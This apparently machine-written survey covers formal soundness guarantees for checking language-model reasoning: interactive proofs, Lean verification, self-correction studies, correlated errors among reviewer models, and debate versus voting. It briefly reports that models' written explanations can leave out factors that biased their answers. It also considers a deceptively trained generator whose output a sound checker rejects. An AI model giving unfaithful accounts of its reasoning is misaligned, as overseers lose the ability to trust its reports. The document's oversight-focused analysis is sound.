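# Formal guarantees of logical soundness in reasoning by language models

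## What would it mean to guarantee that an argument is sound?

Language models now write long arguments, such as mathematical proofs, legal analyses and software audits. People cannot read all of them, so developers often use a second model to check the first. A formal guarantee of soundness for such a check specifies a class of arguments, a procedure that accepts or rejects them, and a limit on how often the procedure accepts a bad one. Work on these guarantees draws on logic, the part of computer science that treats proof as an exchange between two parties, software that checks mathematics line by line, and statistics. Every guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and much of the difficulty is in identifying them.

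### Valid arguments and sound arguments

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold; everything made of gold is a time-travel device; therefore, all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid but unsound because both premises are false.

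An argument can also be invalid even when its premises and conclusion are true, and this failure is easier to miss. In another of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, every pope lives at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, and therefore John Paul II is a pope. All three statements were true while he was pope, but the argument is invalid because the same reasoning would imply that every Swiss Guard who lives there is a pope. A true conclusion is therefore weak evidence that the argument for it is valid, so tests that grade only a model's final answer don't establish whether its reasoning was good.

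On the dominant view among logicians, validity depends on form alone. The pattern "all A are B, no B are C, so no A are C" is valid whatever the letters stand for, so a program can check it without knowing anything about the world. Checking the form cannot establish whether the premises are true. An argument's form can also be unclear in ordinary English. "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries" may mean that the couple are visiting some dignitaries or that they are themselves dignitaries on a visit, and an inference that is valid on one reading can fail on the other. Logicians use artificial languages to remove the ambiguity, but someone has to choose a reading when translating into them. Logicians also call a whole system of axioms and rules "sound" when every theorem derivable in it is true under all the interpretations it allows.

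### Sampled steps and derived steps

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) defines a language model as a function that takes a finite sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. To produce text, the software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats. In a formal logic, a line can be added to a proof only if a stated rule derives it from the axioms or from earlier lines. Sampling imposes no such condition. Training makes valid steps likely, and very likely in the best models, but a step that does not follow can also have a high probability, especially when it resembles steps that usually do follow.

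"An AI system writes just as fluently when it is wrong," Liu warns, and more capable models still have this problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, about half of them unverified at release. Within days it withdrew three over a sign error and revised fourteen. A model's written steps also don't reliably show how it reached its answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite experiments in which models' step-by-step explanations left out factors that had biased the answer. They propose that the reader check the argument itself, regardless of how the model came to write it.

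Models often work inside larger systems. Liu defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory and instructions. A pipeline joins several model calls or agents so that the output of one is the input of another. Liu describes Rethlas, a small pipeline for proving theorems. One agent writes a candidate proof as a series of lemmas. A second agent, which starts with no memory of earlier attempts, checks the proof and writes a report listing errors and gaps. The two agents repeat this process until a report lists none, but the report is also text sampled from a language model.

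### Soundness and completeness of a verifier

A verifier is a program, model or person that accepts or rejects a piece of reasoning. Two properties describe how far its decisions can be trusted. Both come from the theory of interactive proofs, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 1985, according to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025). In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, which may ask it randomly chosen questions.

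- Soundness: for every false claim and every strategy of the prover, Pr[verifier accepts] ≤ ε.
- Completeness: for every true claim, an honest prover has a strategy with which Pr[verifier accepts] ≥ 1 − δ.

The probabilities come from the verifier's own random choices. The number ε is the soundness error and δ the completeness error.

Freivalds's check of matrix multiplication shows how ε can be made tiny with little computation. A prover claims that the product of two large matrices A and B is C. The verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones, computes A(Br), and compares the result with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results differ with probability at least one half, no matter how the prover chose C, because the verifier draws r only afterwards. Twenty independent rounds bring the chance of accepting a wrong product below one in a million.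 *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) gives six families of tasks whose protocols have a soundness error below 2⁻²³, about one in eight million.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects every claim never accepts a false one. But that verifier is useless, as is one that accepts every claim and is therefore perfectly complete. Between these extremes, accepting fewer false claims tends to mean rejecting more true ones. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a verifier that runs more checks tends to catch more false claims, but it also risks turning away more true ones by mistake.

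In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study this trade-off for verifiers that learn to judge reasoning one step at a time. A learner that must never accept a wrong step has to reject every step that might be wrong. They prove that, for some classes of verifier, allowing a single extra wrong acceptance can eliminate an arbitrarily large number of wrong rejections. They still give more weight to soundness in high-stakes uses. A system that accepts a wrong step builds on it, whereas after a wrong rejection it can usually have the generator try again.

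The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong arguments that a verifier accepts, is a weaker guarantee than ε because it is an average over some collection of wrong arguments, while ε limits the worst case. A verifier with a low average can still have a blind spot, and a prover that finds it can use it every time. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that a language model near the limit of its competence may accept flawed arguments and also reject good ones, so neither the worst-case bound nor the acceptance of good arguments can be assumed.

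### Three kinds of guarantee

Guarantees about reasoning differ in what they entitle a person to claim and in their trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold. The idea of a trusted base comes from computer security. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes programs that come with a proof that they are safe, and lists what the recipient must still trust: the logic, the definition of "safe" and the checker.

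A deductive guarantee establishes that a statement follows from given axioms. For example, on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formally written proof. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, the code compiled, two independent tools confirmed that the proved theorem matched that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

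Together, those four grounds list the parts of the trusted base, which are the formal statement and its definitions, the axioms, the tools that match theorem to statement, the checkers, and the machines that run them. People can inspect or duplicate each part. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a checker written independently of Lean's own checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. For the proof to still be wrong, several programs written by different people would have to share the same fault.

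Under a game-theoretic guarantee, honesty wins if the players play optimally. The best-known case is debate, which *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) describes as a two-player game in which agents make short statements to convince a judge of opposing claims. The hope is that lying is a losing strategy because any false statement gives the opponent something to expose. The trusted base includes the rules of the game, the rewards, the players' skill and the judge's ability to rule correctly on the point that decides the debate. If an argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find, the condition of optimal play fails, and the theorem gives no assurance about that debate.

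Interactive proofs also have two parties, but their soundness needs no such condition. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) notes that it holds even against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power. Interactive arguments, a related kind of protocol, are guaranteed to be sound only against provers that run in polynomial time, roughly those with realistic computing resources. They therefore add an assumption about the adversary to the trusted base.

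A statistical guarantee is an upper bound on the share of wrong outputs that a verifier accepts, for outputs like the ones tested. To obtain it, researchers run the verifier on examples whose correct verdicts they already know, count the errors and compute a bound that holds with high confidence for new examples from the same source. The trusted base therefore includes the labels on the examples, the sampling method and the assumption that future cases resemble past ones. For methods that turn a model's scores into evidence, Zhang and colleagues state explicitly that the guarantee is only as good as the match between the labelled data and actual use. The guarantee also covers the verifier's record across many cases, so it doesn't establish that any particular accepted argument is correct.

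The labels often get less care than they need. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) argues that labels from a second language model are external to the first model but not independent of it, because both models tend to go wrong in the same ways. Running the code or measuring the quantity gives a reference whose errors have a different origin. Yin's argument is mainly conceptual, and experiments are needed to measure how strongly the errors of two particular models coincide.

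### Why the generator can remain untrusted

If the final check is sound, nobody has to trust whatever produced the argument. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes how this works for ordinary software. For example, a program might be asked whether each point in a graph, a set of points joined by lines, can be coloured red or green so that every line joins two different colours. A conventional program answers only yes or no, and its user cannot tell a correct answer from a bug. A certifying program also returns a witness. The witness for "yes" is the colouring, and the witness for "no" is a closed loop with an odd number of lines, around which the two colours cannot alternate. A short checker then checks the colouring or the loop line by line. Its user needs to understand why an odd loop rules out a colouring, but not how the program found the loop.

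The same holds if a language model supplies the witness, even if the model is careless or was trained to deceive. A sound checker rejects its bad arguments, but completeness suffers because fewer true claims get through. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) draws a similar distinction, noting that a model can answer some problems wrongly and still give correct, checkable proofs on others. The principle is old in work on proof assistants. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, explains that someone who completely distrusts a supplied proof can write the checker for it. The trusted code can also be short, at fewer than 2,700 lines in the system that *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* presents.

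*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes two episodes from 2026 that show what this means in practice. Alpöge published no conventional paper on the Riemann hypothesis, explaining that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument. An ordinary submission would have failed for that reason, but it made no difference to the checkers. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had submitted a proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought the proof probably contained a hidden mistake and recommended Lean. Formalizing the last step forced Fukui to state a claim that the manuscript had neither stated nor proved.

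The generator of a proof must not be able to influence the checker. For this reason, the Lean community ran its checks on an inert export of the proof, which malicious code in the source files could not affect. The check must also cover the claim that people later make. Substituting 3 into x² = 9 shows that 3 is a solution, but not whether there are others. Readers also still have to trust the statement and the definitions. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course text, describes the aim as concentrating trust in code and rules small enough to inspect.

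### Base rates

When the check is only mostly sound, the reliability of the accepted proofs also depends on the quality of the generator. Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate proofs, of which 100 are correct, and a verifier accepts 95% of the correct proofs and 5% of the wrong ones. It accepts 95 correct proofs and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. About a third of the 140 accepted proofs are therefore wrong, more than six times the 5% false acceptance rate.

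In general, let b be the share of candidates that are correct, a the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. The share of accepted candidates that are wrong is then

f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + ab].

Real verifiers can do much worse than the one in the example. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports a language model that, on a set of mathematics problems, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. At those rates, 78% of the proofs it accepted from the same 1,000 candidates would be wrong. A specialised model in the same survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Only 23% of the proofs it accepted would be wrong, but it would reject 39 of the 100 good proofs. These rates come from particular test sets and would change on research-level proofs, so the percentages are only illustrations.

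On hard problems, b can be very low. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system screened 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. Human experts evaluated the results and classed 13 problems as addressed, five by apparently new solutions and eight by solutions already in the literature. These figures count problems rather than individual proofs, so they do not give b directly, but they suggest how rare success can be. If only 10 of the 1,000 candidates were correct, a verifier that accepts 95% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones would accept a set of proofs of which 84% were wrong. Keeping the wrong share below 1% in the original example, with 100 correct candidates, would require reducing the false acceptance rate from one in 20 to about one in 940.

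Retries increase the chance that a verifier will accept a wrong proof. Suppose a generator keeps submitting proofs until the verifier accepts one, and each wrong proof has an independent 5% chance of passing. Even if the generator never finds a correct proof, it has a better than even chance of acceptance by its fourteenth attempt.

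## Which errors does a model miss when it checks its own reasoning?

A language model can check its own reasoning without a second model, proof assistant or human reader. A developer asks the model to solve a problem, look for mistakes in its solution, and then revise it. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model receives no outside information, such as the result of a calculation or a hint that its first answer was wrong. The revised solution will still contain an error if the model misses one or replaces one with another.

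### Detecting an error and correcting it

Detection and correction are separate tasks, and success at the first does not ensure success at the second. Let b again be the share of first answers that are correct. Of the wrong answers, let d be the share that the critique rejects, and c the share of those rejections that lead to a correct answer. Of the correct answers, let r be the share that the critique rejects, and h the share of those rejections that lead to a wrong answer. One round then changes the share of correct answers by

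(1 − b)dc − brh.

The first term is the gain from wrong answers that become right, and the second is the loss from right answers that become wrong.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) gives figures from which all five quantities can be calculated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, solved 52 of 100 olympiad mathematics problems on its first attempt, then reviewed its solutions without access to the correct answers. It rejected 41 of the 48 wrong answers, so d was 0.85, but it also rejected 18 of the 52 correct ones. Of the rejected answers, nine wrong ones became correct and three correct ones became wrong. The net gain was six problems, which could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

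The loss would have been larger if the model had followed its own critiques. In 15 of the 18 false rejections, the model repeated its original, correct answer when revising. In the other three, it switched to a wrong answer. If it had done so in all 18, it would have finished with 43 correct answers, nine fewer than without any review.

The same critique looks better as a filter. The model accepted 41 of its solutions, and only seven of them were wrong, so the share of wrong answers fell from 48% to 17%, but it also rejected a third of the correct solutions. A false acceptance rate of 15% is far from a guarantee, and Tanveer describes the study as a pilot. To stay within a provider's limits, the reviewer saw only the last 2,000 characters of long solutions, which may have hidden some errors and made some correct solutions look incomplete.

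### Self-correction without outside feedback

Early results on self-correction conflicted. Tanveer recounts that researchers reported gains from Self-Refine, a method that uses repeated self-feedback, whereas Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that intrinsic self-correction did not improve reasoning and often made it worse. Later work suggested that models needed outside information to correct themselves. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) cites experiments by Gou and colleagues in which models could correct themselves with calculators and code execution, but not with purely verbal feedback. All these experiments used models that are now several generations old.

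Researchers then asked whether models were failing to find mistakes or failing to correct them. Tyen and colleagues found that models had trouble locating a logical mistake but could usually correct it once told where it was. Tanveer's results seem to point the other way, since models detected many errors but repaired few. The two findings are compatible if rejecting a solution is easier than locating its error. A reviewer that rejects 85% of wrong answers and 35% of right ones flags many solutions, but a rejection alone does not identify the line to change.

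In 2025 Tsui, as summarised by Song, described a self-correction blind spot in which models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors when the text came from elsewhere. The models therefore knew enough to correct the errors, and the difference lay in how the text reached them. One practical response is to review the finished text in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it. In an earlier experiment by Song, this raised a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms from 24.6% to 28.6%, while reviewing twice within the original session gave 21.7%. Even in a fresh session, the reviews remained poor by any practical standard.

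Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, measured the two tasks on a larger scale, testing five models on four sets of mathematics and science questions with both debate and self-correction. Their detection rate is the share of cases in which the model changes the answer it is checking. Their conditional miscorrection rate is the share of those changes that produce a wrong answer. The detection rate varied more than tenfold across models and tests, while the miscorrection rate ranged from 53% to 94% across all 14 groups they analysed.

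In the self-correction runs, between 65% and 89% of revised answers were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, revised 126 answers to graduate-level science questions, and about two thirds of the new answers were wrong. Tanveer's model changed 35 answers, of which 26 (74%) ended up wrong.

Nilayam and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of the changes started from a correct answer, so nearly all the failures replaced one wrong answer with another. These percentages therefore don't show how often revision spoils a correct answer. Most revisions in their experiments didn't help, and the remaining changes corrected wrong answers. Their measure of detection is indirect, because it counts a model as detecting an error if it recomputes an answer and happens to get a different number, but not if it notices a problem and keeps its answer.

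Difficulty probably explains much of the pattern. A model's wrong answers are concentrated on the problems it finds hardest, where a second attempt is also likely to fail. The study's highest miscorrection rates were for a very small model on school mathematics and for GPT-4.1 on competition problems. On problems well within their ability, models rarely changed an answer, and accuracy stayed the same however many rounds the researchers ran.

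### More rounds and more false alarms

In a test by Song, reviewing a text a second time found slightly more errors but raised many more false alarms. The test used 30 texts (computer code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each containing five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, reviewed them in fresh sessions. A single review found an average of 2.6 errors per text and raised 5.2 false alarms. In another version, the reviewer asked questions about the text, a separate session answered them, and a new reviewer checked the text again using the questions and answers. This found 3.0 errors and raised 8.5 false alarms. A second review with no information from the first found 3.1 errors and raised the most false alarms, 9.7 per text.

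Song attributes the false alarms to asking reviewers to report something new after the first round has found the easy errors, which leads them to speculate. Some reviewers also criticised the author's answers in the conversation about the text instead of the text itself. The count of false alarms may be somewhat too high, because any finding that matched none of the planted errors counted as false, even if it was a real mistake.

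When a model revises its reasoning in a loop, each false alarm can lead it to change something that was right. For this reason, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets an explicit limit on false rejections and then tries to catch as many wrong solutions as possible within that limit. Its tool, OSVerify, splits the review between two agents. One divides the solution into parts and proposes possible errors. The other classifies each proposed error separately as not real, minor or substantial. OSVerify rejects a solution only if the second agent confirms an error. Both agents see the whole problem and solution, because a correct step can look wrong in isolation.

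Liu, whose group developed OSVerify, reports results with gpt-oss-120b, a model chosen because it is weak, under a limit of 5% on false rejections. On two of three sets of mathematical solutions, a single review by the model could meet the limit only by accepting every solution. A vote among 16 reviews caught between 36% and 69% of wrong solutions, depending on the set, while OSVerify caught between 58% and 85%. Organising the same model's checks better therefore made a large difference, but OSVerify still missed between 15% and 42% of the wrong solutions.

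### Have stronger models changed the picture?

Recent models are much better at finding errors in other people's work. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 that looked for objective mistakes, such as faulty formulas and calculations, in published AI papers. Human experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263, or 83%. That figure does not measure how many mistakes the checker missed, and the checker was not reviewing its own work.

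Evidence on how the strongest models check AI-written proofs comes mostly from individual cases. Liu describes two from the second half of 2026. In the first, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture about two ways of constructing a basis, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro fixed it, and ChatGPT and Codex checked the new version three more times without finding a problem, but OSVerify found a second error, also fatal to the argument. In the second case, Liu and two colleagues had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for over 55 years. An early draft passed twelve rounds of checks by Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, and by two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, but OSVerify found an error affecting three places in the argument and suggested fixes.

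Both cases were reported by people with an interest in the tool that succeeded, and there is no count of the drafts on which it found nothing or was wrong. They still show that a draft can contain a serious error even after the best models of late 2026 have reviewed it many times in a row and found none. In the Manin case, OSVerify ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than some of the models that had missed the error. The knowledge needed to recognise the mistake was therefore already available, but the models had not applied it to the right line in the ordinary reviews.

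### The OpenAI withdrawals

The largest test of how well unaided readers can check machine-written mathematics began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts mentioned earlier. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave its internal model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups.

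OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which OpenAI recorded in the project's public change log. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. One of the three concerned the algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is a Millennium Prize problem.

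A simplified example shows how one wrong sign can undermine a later paper. Suppose an author wants to build an object with a certain property, and the property holds only if two quantities cancel. With a minus sign, x − x = 0 and the construction works. If the correct sign is a plus, the total is 2x, and the object lacks the property unless x is zero. A second paper may then assume that the object has the property and reason correctly from there. Its argument is valid but unsound, because its first premise is false. A reviewer who reads only the second paper and accepts the construction will find no mistake.

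OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and an updated citation, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). A spokesperson told reporters that the company would correct errors where it could and withdraw papers where it could not, and said the process was iterative, as it is for other research manuscripts. Outside mathematicians did part of the checking after publication.

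The seventeen withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that figure mainly reflects how much of it people had read by then. Liu's group ran OSVerify on eleven of OpenAI's preprints, all on prominent problems, and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. The eleven preprints were not a random sample, so the rate for the whole release could be lower.

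An earlier OpenAI release had a better record. On 1 August 2026 the company announced ten results, all with proofs in Lean. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of these results and found no confirmed substantive error remaining in any principal result. The comparison favours formal checking, but it isn't controlled. People had prepared the August manuscripts with the model's help, there were only ten results, and some of the assessments left large parts of the arguments unchecked.

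People have also misjudged informal proofs. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research problems posed by mathematicians. Its process had included exchanges between an internal model and ChatGPT to verify the proofs. OpenAI at first thought its proof for the second problem was likely correct, but changed its view after reading the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

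### How many accepted proofs fail a human check?

Google DeepMind's screening of 700 Erdős conjectures, mentioned earlier, gives a fuller count, because people graded nearly everything that the model's own check had passed. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent, Aletheia, which writes a solution in ordinary language and then applies its own verifier, also in ordinary language. For 212 problems, it returned a solution that it rated potentially correct. The human graders could not settle 12 of these, often because the question was open-ended. They found 137 of the other 200 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct.

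More than two thirds of the solutions that passed the model's check therefore failed the human one. That share depends on the base rate of wrong solutions, so it does not give the verifier's false acceptance rate, which is the fraction of wrong solutions it accepts. If Aletheia's other 488 problems had all ended in wrong solutions that its verifier rejected, the verifier would have accepted 137 of 625 wrong solutions, or 22%. The rate would be higher if some of those 488 attempts had produced no complete solution. The rate per draft could be lower, because Aletheia revises its drafts before returning one.

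Only 13 of the 63 correct solutions answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 relied on interpretations that the graders judged mathematically meaningless, and these often made the problem trivial. Aletheia ran in December 2025, and newer models would probably produce fewer flawed proofs. They would not necessarily misread fewer questions, because a model that is better at proving things can still solve the wrong problem.

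### A classification of surviving errors

Sign and bookkeeping slips are the smallest errors that survive review. OpenAI's three withdrawals came from one such slip. A wrong sign leaves the surrounding prose unchanged, so a reader following the general plan of the proof has no reason to stop at it. Reviewers make the same kind of slip. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an audit that appeared to find a serious error in a proof about quantum information. The formula concerned the probability that an event fails, which the manuscript marked with a bar over a letter. Software that extracted text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the formula appeared to give the probability that the event succeeds. The objection was right about the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after checking the typeset page.

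Unmet conditions arise when a proof uses a result without showing that the result's hypotheses hold. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes an example from algebra. GPT-5.6 Sol spent eight days translating almost the entire paper into Lean. A comparison with the manuscript then showed that two branches of the main theorem relied on extra hypotheses that did not follow from the paper's assumptions. Each step had passed Lean's check, but the formal theorem was weaker than the one in the paper. Further work removed the extra hypotheses.

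A proof can also fail in only some of the cases it has to cover. In the same project, the original arguments for sizes three and four contained gaps that several independent AI reviews had missed. An attempt to write the arguments in Lean exposed the gaps on its second day, and the model repaired them. Reviewers can also report a missing case when nothing is missing. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared machine-written proofs with human ones. Two experts confirmed 26 of the errors it flagged but rejected its complaint that some proofs omitted cube numbers. The human proofs covered cubes, but the propositions mentioned only squares, so the proofs without cubes were complete.

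Words such as "clearly" and "direct" can stand in for a missing step. One of OpenAI's August manuscripts calls an optimisation "direct" without showing the calculation. Sienicki and Sienicki class this as an omission in the exposition, since a reader can probably supply the steps without changing the claim. They distinguish this from an unresolved gap, where a necessary step lacks sufficient justification, and from a confirmed error, which requires something definite, such as a counterexample or an invalid inference. The boundary can be hard to draw. Two assessments of another August proof found no confirmed error, but one recommended minor revision and the other major revision because the analysis was too compressed to check. If a model's critique reports only "a gap", a reader can't tell which of these problems it has found.

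A correct conclusion can hide faulty steps. The eleven OpenAI preprints are the clearest example, since each contained a mistake but kept its main conclusion after revision. Tanveer graded only final answers, as did Nilayam and colleagues, so a solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning counted as correct, and a reviewer that rejected it would have counted as mistaken. Some of the 18 false rejections in Tanveer's study may therefore have been justified.

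Finally, a model may accept a faulty premise or question from the person who asked. For example, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem, number 75 in the Erdős database, which the database had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then told Feng and colleagues that Erdős's own wording was flawed and did not express the question he intended. Rereading the proof could not have revealed this, because the proof was correct. Feng and colleagues add that formal verification would not have helped either.

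## Which errors survive when several models review or debate?

A developer who doubts one model's check can have several models review a proof separately and vote, or have them debate by reading each other's answers and revising their own. An error survives if every reviewer misses it, or if the reviewers who miss it outvote or persuade those who notice it. Using several reviewers therefore helps only to the extent that they miss different errors.

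### Effective voters

If three reviewers each judge a proof correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. This is the probability that all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) plus the probability that exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). With nine such reviewers, the majority would be right 98% of the time. If the reviewers always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

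*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces the case for panels of models to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, approaching certainty. On hard problems, both conditions can fail. If three independent reviewers are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right just 35% of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer.

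Real reviewers usually fall between independence and perfect agreement. Let r be the correlation between one reviewer's being right and another's, so that r is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always succeed and fail together. The effective number of voters among n reviewers is then

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula, which Kohli credits to Kish (1965), comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, but averaging correlated scores reduces it less. The effective number is how many independent scores would give the same variance. With n = 3 and r = 0.8, it is 3/2.6, or about 1.15. Adding reviewers of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

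A simple model gives a rough idea of a vote's accuracy, which the effective number alone does not determine. Suppose the three reviewers share a single verdict 80% of the time and judge independently otherwise. Then r is exactly 0.8, and the majority is right 81.9% of the time, barely better than the 80% for one reviewer.

The effect on false acceptances is larger. If each reviewer accepts 20% of wrong proofs and a proof needs all three approvals, independent reviewers would pass 0.8% of wrong proofs. In the same simple model with r = 0.8, the three reviewers would pass 16.2%. A developer who based a guarantee on multiplying the three error rates would therefore understate false acceptances by a factor of about twenty. The same arithmetic applies to schemes that vote on each step of a long task.

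### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and 349 models' answers to another set of 12,032. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% among the 71 models, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Among the 349 models it was 42%, against 13% by chance.

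Kim and colleagues found that models agreed on more wrong answers when they came from the same company or shared a base architecture. Pairs of accurate models also agreed on more wrong answers, even after the study controlled for company and architecture. A stronger reviewer makes fewer mistakes, but other strong reviewers are more likely to make the same ones.

These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong at once, so they are not values of r. Shared wrong answers matter when models vote, because two models with the same wrong answer can outvote a third with the right one. They also matter when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used single models as judges and found that each overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the errors they shared as correct.

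Kohli measured r directly, on a task close to elementary logic. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors on 1,000 pairs was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%), whereas models with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% if their errors had been independent. Giving the better models more weight recovered little of the shortfall.

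Some of this shared error may come from the tests themselves. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct and drew a third of the pairs from those on which the annotators disagreed most. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a large benchmark that all 37 models it examined got wrong, and traced some of the agreement to flaws in the questions.

Models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

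Missing premises are especially likely to get past several reviewers. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models could detect omissions, contradictions and fabrications planted in chains of reasoning. Omissions were the hardest to detect for every model and for human readers. A reviewer has to notice that a premise is absent, whereas a contradiction can be found by comparing two sentences in the text.

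A shared prompt can also push reviewers towards the same mistake. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, show that loaded wording changes how accurately models answer factual questions. One of their examples asks which health risks science has proved for the food additive MSG, which presupposes that there are some. They argue that similar models in a debate can reinforce the presupposition. By the same reasoning, asking five reviewers to confirm that a proof is correct could bias all five towards agreeing.

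### Debate compared with voting

In the usual form of multi-agent debate, each model answers a question alone, reads the others' answers and reasons, and then answers again. After a few rounds, a vote decides the final answer. Any comparison with a single model therefore mixes the effect of discussion with the effect of voting on several answers.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared majority voting with several forms of debate on seven benchmarks. They ran five copies of a small model and took the vote on the initial answers, before any debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best debate 73.8% and the vote 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. On two benchmarks, a larger, 32-billion-parameter model did about equally well with voting and with the best debates.

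They explain this with a mathematical model in which each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer. If an agent starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, its chance of answering correctly is 60%. If it then sees five answers, including its own, from agents with the same weights, on average three will be right and two wrong. Its weights become 9 and 6 on average, so its chance is still 60%.

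The count may differ in any particular debate. Four right answers would raise the chance to 10/15, or 67%, and two would lower it to 8/15, or 53%. These gains and losses cancel when averaged over all possible debates. A process whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale if the agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to. In that case, debate doesn't raise any agent's expected correctness, and the gain comes from the vote.

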